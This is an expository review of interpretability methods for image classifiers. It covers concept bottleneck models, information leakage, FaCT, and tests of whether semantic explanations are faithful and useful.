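Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are trained on images that people have labeled with concepts such as "black crown" or "yellow belly". The network learns to predict these labels, and a final classifier predicts the class from the concept outputs alone. If this classifier is linear, each concept's contribution is its output times a fixed weight. In principle, such a model meets all four criteria for a semantic explanation and leaves no remainder.

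Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by applying ELUDE to a bottleneck model trained on 200 bird species and 112 attributes. Human labels for those attributes reproduced only 29.4% of the model's predictions, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Adding eight unlabelled features, each a weighted sum of the model's own concept outputs, raised agreement above 80%. On average, only two of the ten most important attributes for each species in ELUDE's explanation were also among the ten most important in the bottleneck's final layer.

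Some of this gap comes from ELUDE's data. ELUDE uses people's labels for the attributes, while the model works from its own predictions, which are sometimes wrong. ELUDE also had only about 17 training photographs per species. But Ramaswamy and colleagues point to another cause, that the exact values of the concept outputs matter. When the bottleneck model's developers tried to push those values towards yes or no, its accuracy dropped significantly.

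Researchers call this leakage. For example, the output for "blue wing" might usually be 0.81 for one species and 0.86 for another. Both values indicate a blue wing, but the final classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation would then attribute the decision to a blue wing that both birds have.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for concept i as

leakage = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y) )

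where ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ is the true label and y is the class. I is mutual information, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before one knows anything. With four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits. If two species have blue wings and two don't, the true label provides 1 bit, or half of what one needs. If the predicted value is different for each species, it provides all 2 bits. The leakage is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

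*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. An energy-based model had by far the least leakage, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, which is worse for an explanation than leakage.

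*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, in which a concept's representation carries extra information about the class, from inter-concept leakage, in which it carries information about other concepts. For example, if the "wing" output also carries information about the beak, the explanation may credit the wing with evidence from the beak.

An obvious remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the final classifier uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" bottlenecks and argues that concept embeddings tend to make leakage worse. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify bird species from different parts of a model. Rounding the concept scores lowered a probe's accuracy by 0.58 percentage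 points when the concept labels came from the species and by 5.11 points when they came from individual photographs. In the same two cases, a probe that used a concept embedding model's internal vectors beat one that used its concept scores by 5.30 and 16.34 points, so the vectors contain considerably more information about the species than the scores the user sees.

Concept bottlenecks can avoid leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if predictions depend on what the concepts mean. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. A label-free bottleneck, which gets its concept labels from a model like CLIP rather than people, leaked strongly because its final classifier uses continuous concept values.

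### Concepts from the wrong part of the image

A bottleneck without leakage can still mislead if it predicts a concept from the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) argues that a model should predict a concept only from the region where it appears. The lipstick detector described earlier breaks this rule by relying on features around the eyes. In a bottleneck model, its output would have the label "lipstick" and an exact contribution to the score, even if the mouth had no effect on that output.

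The paper treats this as separate from leakage, because it can occur even when the lipstick output contains no extra information about the class. Rounding that output to yes or no wouldn't help.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, report that label-free bottlenecks often attend to regions unrelated to the concept. To correct this, they learn a prototype for each concept, a typical feature of the local regions where the concept appears. The prototype helps the network find the region from which to predict the concept.

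### Replacing the final classifier

Most existing networks have no concept layer. A post-hoc bottleneck keeps such a network up to its last layer, converts the activations into named concepts and trains a new classifier on them. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, but, as with CAM, the explanation describes the modified network rather than the original.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the named concepts mean anything. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concepts with random combinations of activations. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of small images, accuracy rose with the number of random combinations and approached that of the original network. Bottlenecks with real concept names did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

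The two-filter example shows how this can happen. Let the activations be a₁ and a₂, and invent two concepts:

"fur" = 2a₁ − a₂ and "ears" = a₁ + a₂

For activations (3, 2), the arbitrarily named concepts "fur" and "ears" have values 4 and 5. A new classifier with weights −1/6 and 5/6 gives −0.67 + 4.17 = 3.5, exactly the original score. The same weights work for every image because they undo the mixing and then apply the original weights. Schmalwasser and colleagues show more generally that when activations lie in a space of m dimensions, a classifier using at least m random concepts can recover the activations and therefore the original prediction.

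They then examined the concepts directly, using artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. For each bottleneck, they compared the trained classifier with an oracle. The oracle applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, so it can't compensate for concepts that mean something other than intended.

| How the bottleneck learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Oracle classifier |
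|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifiers were almost perfect in every row, so the failures don't show up in their accuracy. Random errors in the labels did little harm because they average out during training, but systematic errors don't. If a labelling model outputs "boat" whenever it detects water, the network learns to output "boat" for water too.

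The most striking result is for Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. Its concept accuracy was probably high because most concepts are absent from most images, so a detector that rarely finds anything is usually right. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, but here it had to label geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% therefore shows how badly a bottleneck can fail without losing accuracy, but not how badly it usually fails on photographs.

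Schmalwasser and colleagues also offer a check for bottlenecks that learn their concepts from a separate set of images. They train a classifier to tell those images from the task's images, which requires no concept labels for the task itself. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the less one should trust the concepts. In their experiments, this measure correlated with the concepts' actual errors at more than 0.9.

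### Two attempts to repair the bottleneck

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) accept that leakage is serious and try to limit it in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Their method takes its concepts from the original network, so nobody has to guess in advance which ones are needed. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the activations, and GPT-4.1 names each one from ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new bottleneck learns from these labels.

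They train the bottleneck on separate labels instead of using the autoencoder's latents, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a latent detects. This should bring each concept closer to its name, but it also moves the model further from the original network.

To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues restrict how many concepts a prediction can depend on. They count the fewest concepts needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contribution. If four concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the first three total 9.5 out of 10, so the count is three. With an average count of five, the model reached 72.18% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.15% for the original network and 62.20% for a label-free bottleneck. On bird species, it reached 73.70%, against 76.67% for the original.

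They also tested random words as concepts. An earlier method looked for each concept only in images of the classes that a language model associated with it. With random words, that method nearly matched the original network's accuracy using one or two concepts per prediction. If the label "long beak" can be positive only on pictures of herons, learning it is almost the same as learning to recognise herons.

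With De Santis and colleagues' own method, real concepts outperformed random words when predictions depended on three to five concepts, but the two performed about equally well from about ten concepts onwards. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains and that the step from image to concepts is still a black box.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes the trained final classifier because it can undo a random mixture. The model adds two layers to CLIP. One turns the image into concept strengths, and the other does the same for a description of the class. The model multiplies the two strengths of each concept, rescales the products and adds up the largest ones. If stripes are strong both in the photograph and in the text "zebra", they contribute a lot to the zebra score. Accuracy was on average 3.94% lower than CLIP's on datasets the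 model had trained on, and 9.84% lower on datasets it had not.

This makes the last step easy to follow, but it doesn't rule out leakage. Shi and colleagues train both concept layers partly to predict the class correctly, which can push the layers to encode more than the concepts. For classification, they also search each image only for concepts associated with its class, a practice that De Santis and colleagues found to cause leakage. And because the model sets negative strengths to zero, no concept can count against a class.

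### FaCT: concept contributions that add up to the score

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes the whole network traceable, including the step from image to concepts. It combines sparse autoencoders with B-cos layers, which have no bias terms.

Bias terms are the reason that the formula for an ordinary CNN, y = Σ g·x + b, leaves a constant that belongs to no filter. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) explains how B-cos layers avoid it. A B-cos unit has a weight vector ŵ of length one and computes

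output = (ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. Take B = 2, ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (24, 7). The weighted sum is 20 and the cosine is 0.8, so the output is 16. One can also multiply the weights by the cosine, which gives (0.48, 0.64), and treat the output as a plain weighted sum: 0.48 × 24 + 0.64 × 7 = 11.5 + 4.5 = 16. No constant is left over.

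The cosine makes the output smaller unless the input points in the same direction as the weights. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that one can rewrite a ReLU network as a similar weighted sum, but its weights don't generally resemble the patterns they detect.

FaCT's sum follows in five steps:

1. The lower B-cos layers turn the image into activations F(h,w) at each position.
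2. A sparse autoencoder without biases turns these into concept strengths uₖ(h,w) and keeps only the largest few at each position.
3. It rebuilds the activations as F′(h,w) = Σ uₖ(h,w)·vₖ, where vₖ is the direction of concept k and the sum runs over concepts.
4. The upper B-cos layers receive only F′. For this image, they act as a single set of weights g(h,w), so the score is Σ g(h,w)·F′(h,w), summed over positions.
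5. Substituting step 3 into step 4 and grouping the terms by concept gives

score = Σₖ [ Σ (g(h,w)·vₖ) · uₖ(h,w) ]

where the inner sum runs over positions. The amount in square brackets is the contribution of concept k.

The autoencoder doesn't rebuild the activations perfectly. In a post-hoc method, this error would create a gap between the explanation and the network's score. In FaCT, the upper layers receive only the rebuilt activations, so the score computed from them is the network's actual score, and the error lowers accuracy instead. On ImageNet, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report a drop of less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. They tested two CNNs and a vision transformer.

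The same reasoning works for the lower layers, so a user can trace each concept's strength back to the pixels and see, for example, whether a "lipstick" concept got its strength from the mouth or the eyes. This helps with the problem of locality, although FaCT does nothing to ensure that the strength comes from the mouth.

In one example, the network classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball. Concepts resembling a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports, which helps explain the confusion. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic tool to name the concepts. It named the limbs concept "flexible", and it named two others, which each contributed to only one of the scores, "volleyball" and "basketball". Even an exact figure for how much "volleyball" contributed to the volleyball score explains very little.

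In a study of whether people could make sense of the concepts, 38 volunteers rated interpretability from 1 to 5. The study used 200 randomly chosen FaCT concepts and 60 ordinary channels from a B-cos network, each represented by the ten images that activated it most. Participants rated FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels, in both early and late layers.

Participants also saw some concepts with maps of the relevant pixels and others without. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 points on average. However, the plotted comparison includes only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps. Some of these probably scored low by chance and would have scored higher with new raters even without maps. The study also measured how interpretable a concept seemed, not whether different people would give it the same name.

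FaCT's division of the score is also not the only one that adds up exactly. In the B-cos example, the two inputs contributed 11.5 and 4.5, but multiplying each input by its gradient gives 8.3 and 7.7, which also add up to 16. The two methods differ because the cosine depends on the input, while FaCT treats it as fixed. *SIC* (2025) explains that the weights in B-cos networks change from image to image but stay constant within one explanation. As with an ordinary CNN, a contribution therefore needn't equal the change in the score after removing the concept.

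Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the score faster than removing them in the order given by plain gradients or Sobol indices. In the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after they removed only a few concepts, which were active in every image. They suspect that these concepts represent average activations, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. If so, the concepts act much like the bias terms that B-cos layers remove, except that they appear in the explanation as concepts. FaCT's ranking still did better than the others when the researchers protected these concepts from removal.

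Participants also gave some ordinary concepts low ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation isn't necessarily interpretable, and they leave open whether a network without such concepts could be equally accurate.

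## Testing whether a semantic explanation is correct and useful

An explanation that attributes 47% of a "bird" score to the head may have the wrong percentage, or the filters labelled "head" may respond to something else. Even an accurate explanation may not help the person reading it. Researchers test for these problems separately, and a good result on one test is weak evidence that the explanation would pass the others. Many papers omit these tests. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) cites a finding that a third of papers on explainable AI lack a sound quantitative evaluation.

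### Removing a part

Ablation is the most direct way to test the contribution claimed for a part. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both deleted a part's filters and compared the fall in the score with the claimed contribution. A small difference between the two is good evidence that the network depended on those filters by roughly the stated amount.

However, the effect of removing one part depends on which other parts are present. In the toy network, deleting the standing bird's head lowers the score by 4 and deleting its wing raises it by 3, but deleting both lowers it by 6 rather than by 1. Parts can also substitute for each other. Suppose a network recognises a dog if it detects either eye. Deleting the filters for one eye doesn't change the score, but deleting both sets makes it collapse. An explanation that split the credit between the eyes would therefore fail the ablation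 test, while one that gave them no credit would pass.

Ablation can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. In a real photograph without a head, the filters for ears, fur and necks would respond differently too. Setting only the head filters to zero gives the upper layers a combination that may never occur naturally, and part of the fall in the score may be due to this unusual input. Blacking out a region of the photograph causes the same problem.

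The test also can't show that the filters detect heads. If some of them respond to tails too, deleting them removes evidence about tails, but the result still counts as the head's contribution.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, used removal to check other methods. For each concept, they blacked out its region in 100 images and averaged the change in the predicted probability of a class. They then compared the resulting ranking of concepts with the rankings from TCAV and from post-hoc bottlenecks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none:

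| Method | Faces, three networks | Everyday scenes, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck built on ResNet-18 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

These are poor results, but the comparison is not entirely fair. TCAV measures how often a small step towards a concept raises the score, which differs from the effect of hiding the concept completely. Hiding is also a crude way to remove some concepts. For example, blacking out the mouth to remove "smiling" also removes any lipstick.

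Tokas and colleagues' own method agreed best with their reference. It finds a concept's region with a vision-language model, hides the region and records the change in probability, so it works in nearly the same way as the reference. They acknowledge that this similarity might inflate the method's result and ran another experiment to address this.

An image generator could remove a concept more naturally than a black patch does. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) sets out a test in which an image generator edits the concept out of each image and researchers look at how the explanation changes. However, the generator may change other things along with the concept.

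### Checking explanations against gradients

The two founding papers also checked their explanations against quantities computed from gradients, which is partly circular. For example, the tree's fitness score compares the tree's contributions with the gradients and activations that Zhang and colleagues used to build the tree.

A less obvious case is Chen and colleagues' use of Grad-CAM heatmaps to "prove the correctness" of their animal explanations. Grad-CAM averages a filter's gradient over all positions, while the explainer's prior weight sums it. On a 14 by 14 map, the prior weight is therefore 196 times the Grad-CAM weight, and the training loss removes this factor when it rescales the weights.

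Chen and colleagues trained the explainer to start from Grad-CAM's weights, with negative weights set to zero. If the explainer and Grad-CAM agree afterwards, this mainly shows that the training worked. Where a gradient misrepresents a filter's importance, both methods are likely to make the same mistake.

### Adding and removing concepts in order

For methods that look for directions, such as CRAFT and FACE, the usual tests are deletion and insertion, which remove or add concepts in order of importance. If a few concepts are enough to destroy or restore the prediction, the network's output depends heavily on them.

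These tests use only the order of the concepts. Suppose the true contributions of three concepts are 6, 3 and 1, but an explanation assigns them 4, 3.5 and 2.5. The test removes the concepts in the same order as it would for a perfect explanation, so the result is the same. The concepts' names don't affect the result either, so renaming "fur" to "wheel" wouldn't change the curve.

The tests can even give good scores to uninformative concepts. A single direction that combined everything the network uses to recognise huskies would score extremely well, because removing it would destroy the prediction at the first step. Separate directions for ears, eyes and fur would explain more but score worse.

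Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests do not properly measure faithfulness. Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness, uses a simple linear function to predict the network's output from the concepts, and measures the error across all classes instead of only the predicted one. They also check whether a measure rates random concepts as less faithful than the ones a method has found, as it should. Earlier measures failed this check, partly because they used functions complex enough to compensate for poor concepts. With the linear function, many methods with visually convincing concepts turned out to be unfaithful. Surrogate Faithfulness better tests whether the concepts account for the output, but it can't show whether they have the right names.

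### Swapping concepts between images

Another way to test concepts is to transfer them from one image to another. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, did this with a deepfake detector, a CNN called Xception that classifies faces as real or fake. They learned 16 directions in one of its later layers and wrote each image's activations as

activations = base + u₁·s₁ + u₂·s₂ + … + u₁₆·s₁₆

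Each s is a direction, and each u is a coefficient that measures how far the image lies along that direction from a neutral point, where every concept is on the border between present and absent. One test combined the base of a source image with the 16 coefficients of a target image, then ran the rest of the network on the mixture. The network's prediction for the mixture matched its prediction for the target 87.34% of the time.

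If the directions did not affect the prediction, the mixture should have kept the source's label. The test therefore suggests that the 16 directions together carry much of the information the network uses to distinguish real from fake.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often the labels would match by chance. Vanian and colleagues report neither this rate nor the number of pairs. About 22% of the images in their data were real. If they drew pairs at random and the detector was nearly always right, the two images would already have the same label about 66% of the time (0.22² + 0.78²). A swap that had no effect would then score 66%, so reporting only the pairs with different labels would be more informative.

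A comparison with random directions would help too. About 25 dimensions captured over 90% of the variation in this layer, so swapping any 16 directions within them might transfer a lot of information about the target, even if the directions had no meaning.

In a second test, Vanian and colleagues strengthened or weakened the concepts to which the detector was most sensitive in misclassified images. This corrected the prediction 99.8% of the time. The result shows that changing these concepts can control the output, but not that the concepts caused the original mistakes.

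Neither test depends on the names, some of which are doubtful. Vanian and colleagues named each direction from its overlap with parts of the face, its effect on the score and the images that activated it most. The largest overlap, an IoU of 0.30, was between one direction and hair, but they named that direction "fake-forehead". It was active in nearly all images, real and fake, and had a negligible effect on the output. Another direction was not active in any image, yet it had one of the highest sensitivity scores for "real", 0.98.

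### Images with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a network's prediction on an ordinary photograph. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that an outline of the object, such as a bird, is not a safe reference because the network may also use the background. The paper creates test images by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds differ between training and testing, so an accurate network presumably relies on the shapes. These images can test whether a heatmap highlights the right place, but not whether an explanation correctly divides the network's score among parts.

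Hesse and colleagues designed FunnyBirds to test whether explanations identify the bird parts a model relies on. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each species combines different versions of these parts in its own way. Because the images are computer-generated, researchers can remove the beak and render the same bird again without leaving a black patch or hole.

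The training images include birds with missing parts, so such birds are familiar to the network. If the remaining parts fit several species, training treats all of those species as correct. This training deals with the problem of unfamiliar inputs better than any test on ordinary photographs.

For each test image, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and record how far the score falls. They compare these falls with the importance that the explanation gives to each part:

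correctness = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation)

A value of 1 means the order is always right, and 0.5 means there is no relationship. Suppose removing the tail, beak, eyes, wings and feet lowers the score by 8, 5, 2, 1 and 0. An explanation that gives them 42%, 20%, 18%, 15% and 5% gets a perfect 1, even though the wings account for only 6% of the total fall, not 15%. The test is stricter than a deletion curve about which parts matter, but neither one measures whether the amounts are right.

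Other tests measure completeness. A network doesn't need all five parts to recognise a species, since two or three may be enough to tell it from the other 49. Hesse and colleagues therefore don't penalise an explanation for leaving out the beak if the parts it includes are enough to identify the species. They also check whether the prediction stays the same when only the parts marked as important remain, and whether it changes when those parts are removed.

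In a test of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Explanations from networks with B-cos layers, which FaCT also uses, did better than those from the other methods tested on the same type of network. The ranking of the methods changed from one network to another, so the best method on VGG-16 may not be the best on ResNet-50.

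Correctness was a weakness of every method. Most could find the important areas but not rank them reliably. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods are at fault or a map that gives each area its own importance score is too simple to describe the network. The test also treats each part separately, so interactions between parts could lower the methods' scores.

Most of the methods Hesse and colleagues tested produce saliency maps, and none divides a score among named concepts as IBD or ICE does. The closest is ProtoPNet, a network that explains a prediction by matching patches of the image to patches from its training images, called prototypes. Its correctness was poor. Out of 1,000 patches, only 510 shared a bird part with their prototype. More than a quarter touched none of the five bird parts Hesse and colleagues had defined, and 18.5% covered four or five of them. An explanation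 of the form "this looks like that" therefore may not refer to something a person could name.

Later benchmarks aim to provide known values for how much each feature matters. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier image benchmarks for testing importance across a whole dataset instead of for one image, or for testing where the important features are instead of how much they matter. A semantic explanation needs to be right about how much each feature matters in a particular image. The paper also describes replacing the trained network with hand-written rules, so that the importance of each feature is known. However, such rules have none of the mixed filters that make real networks hard to explain.

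For concept bottlenecks, *Measuring What Matters* lets researchers choose the concepts and control label quality, so they can tell whether a failure comes from the model's design or its data.

### Testing the names

The name given to a concept depends partly on the probe dataset, the set of images used to define the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same networks using different probe datasets and got very different explanations. They also found that many of the concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. A network that can recognise bedrooms more easily than pillows probably doesn't use pillows to recognise bedrooms.

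Comparing a learned direction with the correct one can be a misleading way to check a name, because a concept can be accurate when the directions differ and inaccurate when they nearly match. Schmalwasser and colleagues made this comparison with their artificial images, where the correct directions are known, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. With random errors in a quarter of the labels, the average similarity was only 0.02, but the concepts were still 98% accurate. With one set of visually similar training images, the similarity was 0.97, but accuracy was only 70%, perhaps because the threshold for calling a concept present did not carry over.

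Schmalwasser and colleagues' test for automatic labels has a similar problem. They suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations, because correlated errors are more harmful than random ones. Grounding DINO ranked best, with a correlation of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet the bottleneck trained on its labels was the one whose accuracy dropped to 4% with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

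Someone can also deliberately manipulate a concept explanation. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), Brown and Kvinge made small changes to the example images that define a concept. These changes could make polka dots appear important to a zebra classifier in TCAV's results, or stripes appear unimportant, although the classifier had not changed. An auditor who receives the network and the example images from the same company would have reason to collect new examples.

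In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept detectors respond to the right evidence. They used 40 photographs of retinas and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. One detector was MedSAM, which outlines regions in medical images, and the other was a vision-language model that answered questions about the photographs. They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 combinations of them, and measured how each detector's response changed.

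They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they hid and how much the response changed. For the vision-language model, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 for blood vessels but only from 0.18 to 0.45 for lesions, depending on the dataset, a difference that a single figure for the whole system would not show.

The measures can also disagree about the same concept. On one dataset, lesions were MedSAM's most faithful concept, with a score of 0.62. But when Mollapour and colleagues checked whether the most important regions contained lesions, the AUROC was 0.22, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

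To test stability, they added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs. With the date added, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc hardly changed, with an overlap of 0.96 to 0.98 between the old and new explanations. With the logo, the overlap for blood vessels was only 0.25 to 0.43. But if the logo affects the detector, a correct explanation should change too, so low stability isn't always a fault of the explanation.

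ConceptSMILE doesn't examine a diagnosis or a classifier's score, so a detector could pass all of ConceptSMILE's tests even if the classifier didn't use the concept.

### What people learn from the explanations

The simplest user study is to ask people which explanation they prefer. Zhou and colleagues did this for IBD with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw two explanations of the same prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. For each network and each pair of methods, at least 40 people made a total of 200 ratings. On average, they preferred IBD to CAM, Grad-CAM and explanations based on Network Dissection labels.

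The participants could not know what the network had used to make its prediction. One of them preferred IBD because it "explains more items that are usually in a locker room", which is a judgement about locker rooms rather than about the network. If a network had recognised the room by a watermark, an explanation that correctly named the watermark would probably have seemed less reasonable. IBD also showed several labelled heatmaps, while CAM and Grad-CAM showed one, so participants may have preferred IBD because it gave them more information.

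A second experiment compared networks using the same type of explanation. Participants saw ResNet-50 and another network make the same prediction, and judged from the explanations which network was more reasonable. With IBD, they could tell that ResNet-50 was better than AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. IBD clearly beat CAM on this task, but Zhou and colleagues describe it as similar to or only marginally better than Grad-CAM. People's strong preference for IBD therefore did not mean that it helped them judge networks much better than Grad-CAM did.

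Asking people to judge whether a prediction is correct is a more demanding test. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 participants and four methods, including Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet. The explanations led participants to trust even wrong predictions, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. This null result matters for semantic explanations because ProtoPNet's comparisons between image patches look much more like human reasons than heatmaps do.

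People can also try to predict what the network will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 participants. They first studied a network's predictions along with explanations, then predicted its answers for new images. If they did better than people who had seen no explanations, they must have learned something about the network. The study tested saliency methods on three tasks, and the benefit varied widely between tasks. Müller's review takes its results on leaves and foxes from this study.

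Fel and colleagues later tested CRAFT on the same three tasks, and its concepts significantly improved people's predictions of the network's answers on two of them. This is better evidence of usefulness than a preference or a rating, but people could have learned to make these predictions from a concept that tends to accompany the real cause.

An accurate explanation may still be of little use if it is too long. The human studies in *Overlooked Factors* put the practical limit at 32 concepts, while existing methods often use hundreds. Keeping an explanation short can lower its score on some of the tests above, since adding concepts usually makes it easier to reproduce the network's output.

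### What would happen if the part were absent?

A reader who learns that the head contributed 4 points may assume that the score would be 4 points lower without it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, shows why such conclusions can fail. The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline.
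- Linearity: if one function is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems also require a moderately rich range of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, using the contributions to infer how a model behaves near an input can be no better than random guessing.

A network with a single filter shows why. Suppose the filter's activation is 2, the baseline is 0, and the score is 4 points above its baseline value. Any complete method must give the filter a contribution of 4. But the score could have risen in different ways:

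| How the score rises as the activation goes from 0 to 2 | Effect of halving the activation |
|---|---|
| Steadily, by 2 points per unit | Falls by 2 |
| By 4 points up to 1, then flat | No change |
| Flat up to 1, then by 4 points | Falls by 4 |
| By 6 points up to 1, then down by 2 | Rises by 2 |

The contribution is 4 in every row, so it doesn't determine whether the score would rise or fall if the head were half hidden, let alone by how much.

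This is a worst-case result and may not occur in trained networks. It also depends on the question being asked. A complete contribution does equal the drop in score from removing a part, if removing it means setting it to its baseline and the parts don't interact. In all four rows, for example, setting the activation to zero lowers the score by exactly 4, because zero is the baseline.

ICE meets these conditions at the last layer of a ResNet, where the score is a weighted sum of the concept strengths. In VGG-16, parts can interact in the layers above the top filters. They also interact in the toy network, where integrated gradients assigned the head 8 points, but deleting it lowered the score by only 4.

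Even for a ResNet, the answer is exact only for the activations of that layer. Removing the head from the photograph would cause a change that passes through all the lower layers and could alter the strengths of other concepts. The ears would disappear with the head, and the neck might look different.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out how a network would classify a bird without its head, one can remove the head from the image and check the new score. FunnyBirds makes this possible for synthetic birds because its networks are trained on images of birds with missing parts. With ordinary photographs, the new score also depends on what replaces the head.
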